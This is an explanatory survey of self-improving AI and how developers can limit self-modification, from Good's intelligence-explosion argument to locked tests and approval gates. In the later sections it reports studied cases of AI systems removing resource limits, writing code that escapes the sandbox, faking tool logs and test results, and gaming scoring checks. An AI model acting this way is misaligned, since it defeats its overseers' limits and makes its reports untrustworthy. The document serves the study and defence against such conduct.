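# Limiting an AI system's ability to change itself, and defining when it exceeds human level

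## What self-improving AI is, and the two questions about limiting it

Self-improving AI is AI that helps make a better version of itself. Examples range from a program that rewrites its own instructions to a system that designs and trains its successor. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but it became ordinary engineering in the 2020s, once AI companies began using large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and code) to write much of the software behind the next model. Limiting the process matters because a system that changes itself or builds its successor might improve faster than people can check it.

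### The parts of a modern AI system

Some AI systems rewrite their own code by editing a text file, but much of a modern system's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A large model has billions of weights, and no engineer sets them by hand. Training code, which is ordinary software, sets them by feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output falls from the target, and adjusting the weights a little each time.

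The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the harness and includes in it the standing instructions, stored memories, libraries of reusable skills and rules for when to stop. The survey counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it answers a single query without them.

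The remaining part is the evaluator, which turns a piece of work into a quality score. It may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second model acting as judge, or a person. "Better" has no meaning until someone has picked an evaluator, and Chen and colleagues trace the characteristic failures of self-improving systems to this dependence on the evaluator. They also rank evaluators from most to least trustworthy: proof checkers, tests, models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. In the papers they read, self-improvement tends to be strongest where the evaluator ranks high, though they present this as a pattern and not as a measured law.

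### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic reason for expecting self-improvement to run away comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case in a few sentences. Spelled out, with the steps that Good left implicit, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
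2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than people do. People designed the first one, so it should be able to improve on their work, which is to say on itself.
4. The improved machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to the one after that.
5. The outcome is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

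The opening steps are close to true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 4 and the inference from there to an explosion. Suppose each generation of machine adds half as much ability as the generation before it. The gains then sum to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so ability approaches a ceiling even though every machine designs a better one. An explosion requires designers to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. It also requires that the design work set the pace, rather than chips, electricity or the time that experiments take. Good did not argue for either condition. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he raised the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence, called it "odds on" that there is none, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

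Good also thought the stretch between human level and ultraintelligence would be short. In the 1965 paper, Good suggested that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, but gave no calculation to support this guess. If the guess is right, machines would pass through human level quickly, and anyone who means to act when they reach it would have little time to do so. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

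The 1965 definition requires a machine to surpass everyone at everything before the process starts. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had required only that the machine be "good enough" for people to use it to design a better one, so it could be poor at most of what people do.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

Parts of Good's loop now exist, but they differ enough that using one name for all of them causes confusion. Chen and colleagues classify them by what the system improves and by how far people are removed from the loop. The system may improve its behavior in use, its weights through a phase of training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In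 a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

Of the 1,250 papers, 393 deal with improvement in use, 340 with training, 318 with evaluators, 139 with automated research, and 60 with theory, limits and safety. Nearly all keep a human on the loop, and nearly all study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator until the gains level off. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria for "better", so no fixed external standard remains to measure it against. The corpus is a sample of published papers, classified by one person. It includes work done inside the leading companies only if they chose to publish it.

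In the most literal kind of self-improvement, a system edits its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen. It may rewrite its instructions, save skills for later use or, like the experimental Darwin Gödel Machine, alter its own source code. People can read these changes, which is an advantage, but the changes last beyond the task. Unlike a bad answer, a corrupted skill in a shared library keeps affecting every agent that loads it. Returns have been modest so far. On SkillsBench, a test of how much skill documents help an agent, documents written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain. Several methods from 2026 aim to close that gap. In most of the systems that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only one carefully isolated component changes, and each change is kept or rejected based on a fixed benchmark.

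A model can also train on data it produced, which stores the gains in its weights. In the standard method, STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, software keeps the attempts that reached the right answer, and the model trains on those attempts, becoming slightly better at reasoning before the cycle repeats. In self-play, the model also supplies its own opponents or problems. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players.

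Go has rules that determine who won. Code and mathematics have similar ways to check results, and in those areas this kind of training is the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard. It is less reliable elsewhere. A model that grades its own work tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about, and a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer parts of the original data and degenerates, an effect called model collapse. Training can also be unstable when the evaluator is sound. In one study of training on code, the success rate rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, although the check that determined the reward could not accept a wrong answer as right. Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely sealed loop degrades, but that no practical system needs to be sealed. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

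AI that does the research behind its own successor comes closest to what Good described. Google's AlphaEvolve writes candidate programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It has found faster routines for the matrix multiplications that AI training depends on. A system called A-Evolve-Training went further and ran the whole of post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves) for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks, it proposed changes, launched runs, read the results and chose what to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results did not improve, and the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate. People had still set the objective and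 the range of options.

The same boundary appears in an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered about 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

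Anthropic published a broader measurement in September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from almost none six months earlier. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that "leading" means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work, including the 26%, was rated "collaboration" or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous. A weakness is that Claude did the grading: one instance studied how people and AI had carried out each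 task, and a separate one assigned the level. The rise since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage. METR, an outside evaluation group, has since examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public can see only part of the basis for its conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material allowed more than one plausible interpretation.

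### What people mean by "recursive"

Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Most of its evidence that the industry is heading toward such a system is about code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

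Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the 80% figure is wrong, it is too low. It covers only code that reached production, the attribution method misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining fifth includes files that other software generated automatically. Neither figure measures who decides what to build, and at Anthropic people still make most of those decisions. There is now so much code that human review of it has become a bottleneck, which bears directly on the question of limits.

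Others use the term differently. Some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving a model, and others only to a process that runs without people, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in that article that by the broader definition, AI has been improving itself for years, since developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sees "early signs" of self-improvement in today's systems, but the article calls the prospect distant. It also quotes skeptics who stress the large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole enterprise.

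Much of this disagreement is about definitions. A more useful definition counts improvement as recursive when each version helps to make the next one and the gains carry forward. By that definition, recursive improvement is already under way, and we can try to measure how much it still depends on people, as Anthropic attempts to do with its scale. The definition leaves open whether the gains will grow or shrink from one version to the next. Good's argument depended on the answer to that question but did not provide one.

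### Two separate questions

Limiting such a process raises two practical questions, whether people can keep an AI system from changing itself and at what point a system has passed human level. In practice, a system can improve itself without surpassing people, or the reverse. The two look like a single question in Good's 1965 version because the machine first surpasses people and then improves itself.

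A trained copy of AlphaGo Zero with frozen weights plays Go better than any person and does not change itself. A company could in principle freeze a far more general model in the same way, so proving that a system cannot modify itself would not show how capable it is. Some agents already edit their own scaffolds, though nobody would call them superhuman in general. If Good's 1959 threshold is right, and a machine only has to be good enough at designing machines, then a developer who waits for human-level ability in general before restricting self-modification may act too late.

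Whether an AI system has passed human level depends on the task and on which people it is compared with. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged about fiftyfold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and it would not carry over to real training runs. Even so, the model is far better than people at this one step of AI research, while people are still better at choosing which problems are worth working on.

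A ban on self-modification also doesn't cover every route to a more capable system. A system that cannot change its own weights may still write the training code for a separate successor, and its developers may gladly run it. In 1962, Good described the reverse case, in which a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one for fear of being replaced, and the proposed remedy was to let it improve itself instead.

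One connection between the two questions is that a test of ability describes only the version of the system that took it. If the system can rewrite its scaffold or update its weights, the result starts to go out of date as soon as it does so, and the developer has to test again. Otherwise, the result holds until a person changes the system or gives it new tools. Restricting self-modification can keep a measurement valid for longer, but someone still has to decide what to measure and which people to compare the system with.

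## Deciding what counts as the system's own code

A developer who wants to stop an AI system from changing itself first has to decide what belongs to the system. A rule proposed in March 2024 shows how hard that is. It came from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Turing Award for their research on neural networks. On the second day, the scientists discussed the proposal with senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International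 Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The signatories stated a principle and called for further work to make it operational. That work has to define several words, of which "itself" is the hardest. "Able to" makes this a rule about capacity, so a system that could rewrite itself would break it even if it never did. "Improve" is narrower than "change". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose lowest level is self-modification that need not improve anything, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code. An AI system that swapped one goal for another without becoming more capable would have changed itself in a way people care about, but arguably would not have improved itself.

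### Six test cases

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that consists of a language model, a scaffold and a folder where the agent keeps notes.

An agent might open its scaffold's settings file and double the number of times it may retry a task before asking for help. This is self-modification if "itself" means the whole agent, but not if it means only the model, whose weights are unchanged. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) take the wider view in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They write an agent as (M, H; E), where the model M and the harness H (their word for the scaffold) make up the system, and the environment E lies outside it.

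Every plausible reading of "the system's own code" covers an agent that updates its weights by starting a training run on its own model. But some systems also adjust their weights during ordinary use, to suit the current query or session. Chen and colleagues sort changes by how long they last: a revised answer vanishes when the task ends, these in-use weight updates last for a session, and scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely. A drafter who wants to allow temporary learning has to specify how long a change may last.

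An agent can change its later behavior by writing itself a note, without changing any program file. For example, it might write "the billing tests are unreliable, skip them" in its notes folder and follow that advice a week later. Liu and colleagues count memory as part of the harness, so by their scheme the agent has altered itself. If it had left the same sentence as a comment in a customer's code, the sentence would be part of the environment, even though the agent could read it there just as well.

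An agent could copy its scaffold to another machine, edit the copy and start it, leaving the original untouched. The Beijing signatories anticipated this and extended their rule to exact copies and to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The rule still doesn't cover an altered copy that is clearly weaker, even if that copy can go on to improve itself.

**Training a successor.** The agent writes the training code and prepares the data for a new model. A ban on self-modification can miss this route, so it is the most important loophole to close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can happen through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers working together, without any program editing its own code. The Beijing wording covers only successors of "similar or greater abilities", so somebody has to estimate a model's abilities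 before it exists.

An agent might write a memo that persuades an engineer to make the change it recommends. The Beijing wording allows this, since a human has both approved and assisted. That may be the right result, because engineers at AI companies already accept a great deal of code written by models, and a rule against every change an AI system argues for would end that practice. A drafter wants to exclude approval that the system got by misleading people. The Beijing statement has a separate red line against systems that consistently cause their designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able those systems are to cross the other red lines. Neither rule would prevent a change based on a sincere but mistaken memo.

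The approval requirement is also ambiguous, because it could mean one approval at the start or a separate approval for each change. The post-training system A-Evolve-Training worked for weeks within limits that people had set beforehand. If one approval at the start is enough, it complied throughout. Otherwise, it broke the requirement every time it kept a change.

### Why code and data have no firm boundary

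It is hard to protect a system's code while leaving its data open to change, because a general-purpose computer stores both as the same kind of numbers, and whether a string of numbers is code depends on what reads it. John von Neumann relied on this in the 1940s when he worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. In his design, which Zhang and colleagues revisit, the machine carries a tape that describes how to build it. One module copies the tape without interpreting it, and another reads it as building instructions, so the same tape is data to the first module and code to the second. Altering only the tape changes the machine's offspring, even if the machine's working parts stay the same.

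Locking every program file therefore does not stop a system from running new programs. The system needs only some writable storage and an interpreter, which is a fixed program that treats the stored contents as instructions. A language model works much like an interpreter. Its weights are a data file to the software that loads them, and the notes it reads are also data, but it may follow a sentence in them as an order. An agent with a completely locked scaffold can still program itself by writing instructions in English in its notes.

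A system cannot change code held in read-only storage. It may copy the code into ordinary memory, edit the copy and run it, but working out what an altered version would do is different from becoming that version. Suppose that only the original program can send messages, spend money or change files, and that it treats the altered copy's output as a suggestion, which it judges by its own unaltered criteria. The copy can then reach conclusions that the original would not have reached, but it cannot act on them. This arrangement is particularly useful for protecting a system's goals, because a faulty edit to the goals would affect the simulation but not the real decisions.

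This boundary works only while the copy has no other way to act. An agent with internet access and a budget could rent a server and start the copy there, with whatever powers the server offers. The copy could also act through the original if the original adopted every suggestion uncritically. Read-only storage is therefore a usable boundary if something also controls where copies can run and what they can reach.

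### Three ways to define a self-modification

The simplest rule defines the system's own code **by file**, listing the files that the system may not alter, such as the weights, the scaffold code and the standing instructions. Anyone can check compliance by comparing the files with stored copies. The rule covers very little besides edits to the scaffold and the weights.

A definition **by effect** counts any change that alters how the system behaves later, wherever the change is stored. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, similarly defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system participating in modifying itself, retaining the modifications, and using the revised system afterward. This definition covers the note, and "participates" is loose enough to cover persuasion. Defining self-modification by effect handles copies and successors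 poorly, because running a second system next to the first doesn't change how the first behaves. It is also very broad, since almost any finished task leaves behind files that the agent will read later. On a strict reading, an agent that learns a customer's name has modified itself. Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting a saved piece of work as an improvement to the agent only if it changes something reusable, such as the weights or the harness, but that makes the definition depend on where each thing is stored again.

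The remaining definition, **by reach**, is based on which systems could end up running. The set R contains the present system, every system it could produce by one permitted change, every system those could produce in the same way, and so on. The set A contains the systems that the developer is willing to see running, and the rule is that every member of R must also be in A. Copies and successors get no special treatment, because it no longer matters whether a new system is "the same" as the old one.

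| Case | By file | By effect | By reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a scaffold file | Yes, if listed | Yes | Yes |
| Updating weights | Yes, if listed | Yes, if the update lasts | Yes |
| Writing a note | Only if the notes folder is listed | Yes | Yes |
| Running an altered copy | No | Only if the copy replaces the original | Yes |
| Training a successor | No | Only if the successor replaces the original | Yes |
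| Persuading a person | No | Yes, if indirect causes count | Only if human-approved changes count |

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to take reach seriously. They study programs that contain a description of themselves, simulate it and edit it, and they prove that from a program of this form every possible source code is reachable in a finite number of steps. The edits can extend to the part of the program that does the editing. The theorem shows that a path exists, and gives no reason to think that a given system would take it. They also find no evidence that today's language models have the complete access to themselves that the proof requires. Still, if the permitted changes include unrestricted self-editing, then R contains everything, and approving the starting system guarantees nothing about where it ends up. (The size of R also affects how far a developer can trust tests of a proposed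 change.)

Persuasion is still hard to handle. If changes that people approve count as permitted, R includes any change they can be talked into approving. If those changes don't count, the definition leaves out persuasion. Either way, the drafter needs a separate rule about how people give approval. For the other cases, it is probably sensible to define the aim in terms of reach, use a list of protected files as part of the means of achieving it, and judge the list by how much it shrinks R.

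### What Rice's theorem rules out

Definitions by effect and by reach depend on what programs will do, and mathematics limits how well any checker can determine that. The basic result, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Behavior here means what a program outputs for each input and whether it finishes.

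The proof rests on Alan Turing's earlier result about the halting problem, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input. The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker for some property exists.

1. Consider a program that loops forever and does nothing else. Assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, run the argument with the opposite property.)
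2. Pick some program *b* that has the property.
3. For any program *a* and input *i*, write a new program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like *b*.
4. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* behaves like *b* and has the property. If *a* never halts, *t* never gets past its opening step, so it behaves like the endless loop and lacks the property.
5. The checker's verdict on *t* therefore reveals whether *a* halts on *i*. Since *a* and *i* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

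Whether an edit changes what a program does is undecidable in the same sense, because it means deciding whether two programs always behave alike. Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file still matches its stored copy, so the file-based definition is much easier to enforce.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to safety. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would harm people and allows it to run otherwise. They then describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people if and only if that computation halts, so a perfect harm checker would again solve the halting problem. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as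 the state of the world. They conclude that containment is incomputable, and add that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge accept the mathematics but think people conclude too much from it. The theorem concerns a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, they point out, while engineers need to judge particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The researchers also reject the assumption about superintelligence, since designers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

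The point about particular programs seems decisive. The one about subroutines is harder to apply to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. But running a program in an isolated test environment and installing it as part of the agent are separate permissions, and a rule on self-modification only has to restrict installation. This also weakens a possible reply from Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence so restricted could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. But a system can do unrestricted work on epidemics even if the ways it can change itself are narrowly limited.

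Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless as well as prevent harm. Only a checker that never approves a harmful change and never refuses a harmless one can do both. A checker that refuses every change never approves a harmful one, and no theorem rules it out. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best case in practice is a small but positive error rate. A cautious rule can ensure that all of those errors are refusals of harmless changes.

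### Permitting only changes that a checker can approve

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how much is lost through such caution. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper who can read the code decides which may run. A program must never perform some forbidden act, such as opening a safe. Watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every safe program. One example program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one, so it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every test that anyone could run, but this would not prove it safe.

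Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves of it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never approves unsafe programs cannot approve this one. The search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure. Limiting how long programs may run makes every such question answerable, but in the worst case a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, because a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and the worst-case checking time grows at a similar rate.

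A gatekeeper can avoid having to sort every program by using a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Programs in between can fall on either side. This is easy for self-modification because a developer is rarely obliged to let a system change itself at all. Even an empty list usually meets the condition, so the practical question is how many useful changes the list can include. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is reassuring only if the system proposing the changes is not trying to get them past the gatekeeper, which depends on the system's incentives.

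*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to fill the list. It starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The same idea works for reach, and it doesn't require predicting the whole sequence of changes. If the starting system is in the approved set A, and every permitted change turns a member of A into another member of A, then R stays inside A however many changes the system makes.

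Such guarantees can fail when someone runs the model in a loop. A language model that stops after a fixed number of steps always halts, but an agent that calls it repeatedly may not, so a proof about one call does not cover the agent. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to a final state. They also acknowledge that someone still has to define the property to be guaranteed, which is the main difficulty for human values.

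*Curb Your Self-Modifying Code* (Christen, 2022) presents a small prototype along similar lines, whose control mechanisms confine a program's changes to specific regions of its code. Christen describes the choice of regions as a trade-off, because too much restriction excludes good solutions and too much freedom allows security problems and invalid code.

For the coding agent, a region could be a settings file that holds one of five approved toolsets and a retry limit from 1 to 10. A simple program can check that a proposed edit stays within those values. They allow only 50 configurations, so the company can test them all before it lets the agent switch freely. The notes folder is much harder to treat this way. A checker can limit a note's length, but the note's effect depends on how the model reads it, and even short notes have more possible versions than anyone could test. A cautious rule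 would have to handle notes differently, perhaps by erasing them between sessions or by having a person read them first.

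## Restricting what a system can write to

After deciding which files count as the system's own code, a developer decides which of them to lock. Five restrictions are common: freezing the weights, allowing edits only to named parts of the scaffold, keeping tests and safety rules where the system cannot write, having something other than the proposer approve changes, and keeping old versions to return to. Each restriction also blocks some useful changes, and a few experiments measure how much improvement is lost as a result.

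### Freezing the weights

Freezing the weights leaves only the scaffold open to change. This rules out the changes that people find hardest to inspect, but it also puts a ceiling on improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) defines that ceiling as the best the frozen model could achieve with any scaffold it can construct. The ceiling no longer holds if the scaffold can start a training run. In SEAL, for example, the model writes its own training data and so raises the ceiling, but its performance on earlier tasks declines as the updates accumulate. Freezing the weights avoids this forgetting but gives up the gains from training.

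The ceiling can be far above the starting point. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this with GPT-4 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts the model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own source code, scoring each new version by the average quality of the solutions it produced on practice tasks. On a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy strings of bits, results on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds. One of the improved versions also did better than the original on five kinds of problem that were not among its practice tasks. The score for satisfying random logical formulas, for example, rose from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more.

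### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, extended the idea to a complete coding agent. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple agent, which consists of a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round works as follows:

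1. Fixed software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and moves on to larger sets if it does well.
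5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20.0%. A separate run used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were ordinary engineering, such as more precise editing tools, a step that chooses the best of several attempts at each task, and a record of earlier attempts.

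Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with both scaffolds. It scored 19.0% with the original and 59.5% with the evolved one. A developer who freezes the weights therefore can't treat the score with the current scaffold as an upper limit on what the model can do.

Freezing the weights doesn't preserve safe behavior. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had changed themselves while their weights stayed fixed to unchanged copies. Each group made 3,435 attempts. The agents that had changed themselves had 1,105 safety failures (32%), and the unchanged copies had 833 (24%).

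### Allowing edits only to named parts of the scaffold

A developer can also list the parts of the scaffold that the system may edit and lock the rest. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose small edits to declared parts of its own scaffold, each aimed at a recurring failure. Performance improved for all three models on all three benchmarks tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks whose logs the model never saw. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the rule for accepting edits used the scores on those same tasks. Still, narrow permissions allowed large gains. They also prevent the system from fixing problems that start elsewhere, and the method skips any failure that no editable part could plausibly address.

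The most important part to lock may be the one that produces the improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured how much locking it reduces performance. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never wrote any. The best score was 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system, and 28% on a 50-task sample of Polyglot, compared with 38%. (Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.) The restriction lowered scores by about ten points but kept more than half of the total gain. That looks worthwhile for a developer who is mainly worried about improvement feeding on itself, at least over a run this short.

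Even the full Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the software that maintains the archive and picks parents. Other systems are less restricted. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

### Keeping tests and safety rules out of reach

A limit gives little protection if the system can edit the file that contains it. At first, Zelikman and colleagues limited the number of model calls with code in the program that GPT-4 was improving. GPT-4 often removed these limits when it rewrote the program, and described this as simplification. When nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those programs.

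They also generated 10,000 independent rewrites and searched them for code that would run outside the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the code. Such code appeared in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and adding a warning did not lower either rate. At GPT-4's rate, a loop that makes a thousand edits would produce about four such cases.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a related problem. Claude sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, including invented test results, without running the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault and scored each variant from 0 to 2. One variant scored 1.67 with a partial but real fix. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications but still had the fault. It had interfered with the evidence the detector relied on, which the instructions forbade. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, says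 in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the archive's record of every change helped expose this quickly. Variants gamed the measure less often when they could not see the scoring code.

In that case the agent could not change the scoring code, but it could change some of the evidence that code depended on. A protected area therefore has to include the logs as well as the tests. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and execution logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. It also recommends treating saved memories and learned rules as untrusted, because a few tampered training tasks can lead an agent to write lasting rules that weaken security on later, clean tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system with all of its safeguards in parts the agent could not modify, and advises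 people to review the evolved code before using it.

*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built around this separation. An editable "genome" holds the prompts, tools, skills and memory, while a locked "kernel" holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget and version history. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade goes in the kernel. Locking the scoring programs did not fix flaws in what they rewarded, and the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, still gamed lenient ones four times, usually within a single round.

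The main drawback of this restriction is that a person outside the system has to write good tests and keep them up to date. Ganesan did so for fourteen research problems, then tried giving the job to agents in three further runs. The kernel ran each agent-written test on cases with known answers, and a separate agent tried to find loopholes. Even so, in one run the score pointed in the wrong direction and none of the checks caught it.

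### Having something else approve the changes

An agent that proposes a change usually has reasons to think it is a good one, so its own opinion adds little. In *Self-Harness*, a fixed program accepts an edit only if performance gets no worse on either of two sets of tasks and gets better on at least one. The Infinity Machine's kernel allows a drop of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rise in running cost of at most half. It holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to review, which is sensible because a sudden jump may mean that the agent has gamed the test. (How strict the approver should be, and whether it should demand a proof or a statistical test, is a separate choice.)

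This gate has been used little so far. The system tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected the playbook as too expensive. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports that manual changes to the scaffold were decisive for several of the system's research results, so those results are weak evidence about self-improvement under a gate.

Stricter approval means losing some good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful accepted changes from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Validation results agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, so many of the missed improvements were probably due to poor tests rather than caution. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful change would do and how long it would last.

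*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, November 2026) used a simulated robot arm controlled by a frozen language model, with the safety conditions fixed in advance. The system could edit only a short list of rules and facts. Rules could not contain numbers, and every number in a fact had to come from a measurement the robot had made. A new version also had to complete at least three more validation episodes than the current one, and it could not have more unsafe episodes than the current one, meaning episodes in which the arm or gripper touched the table.

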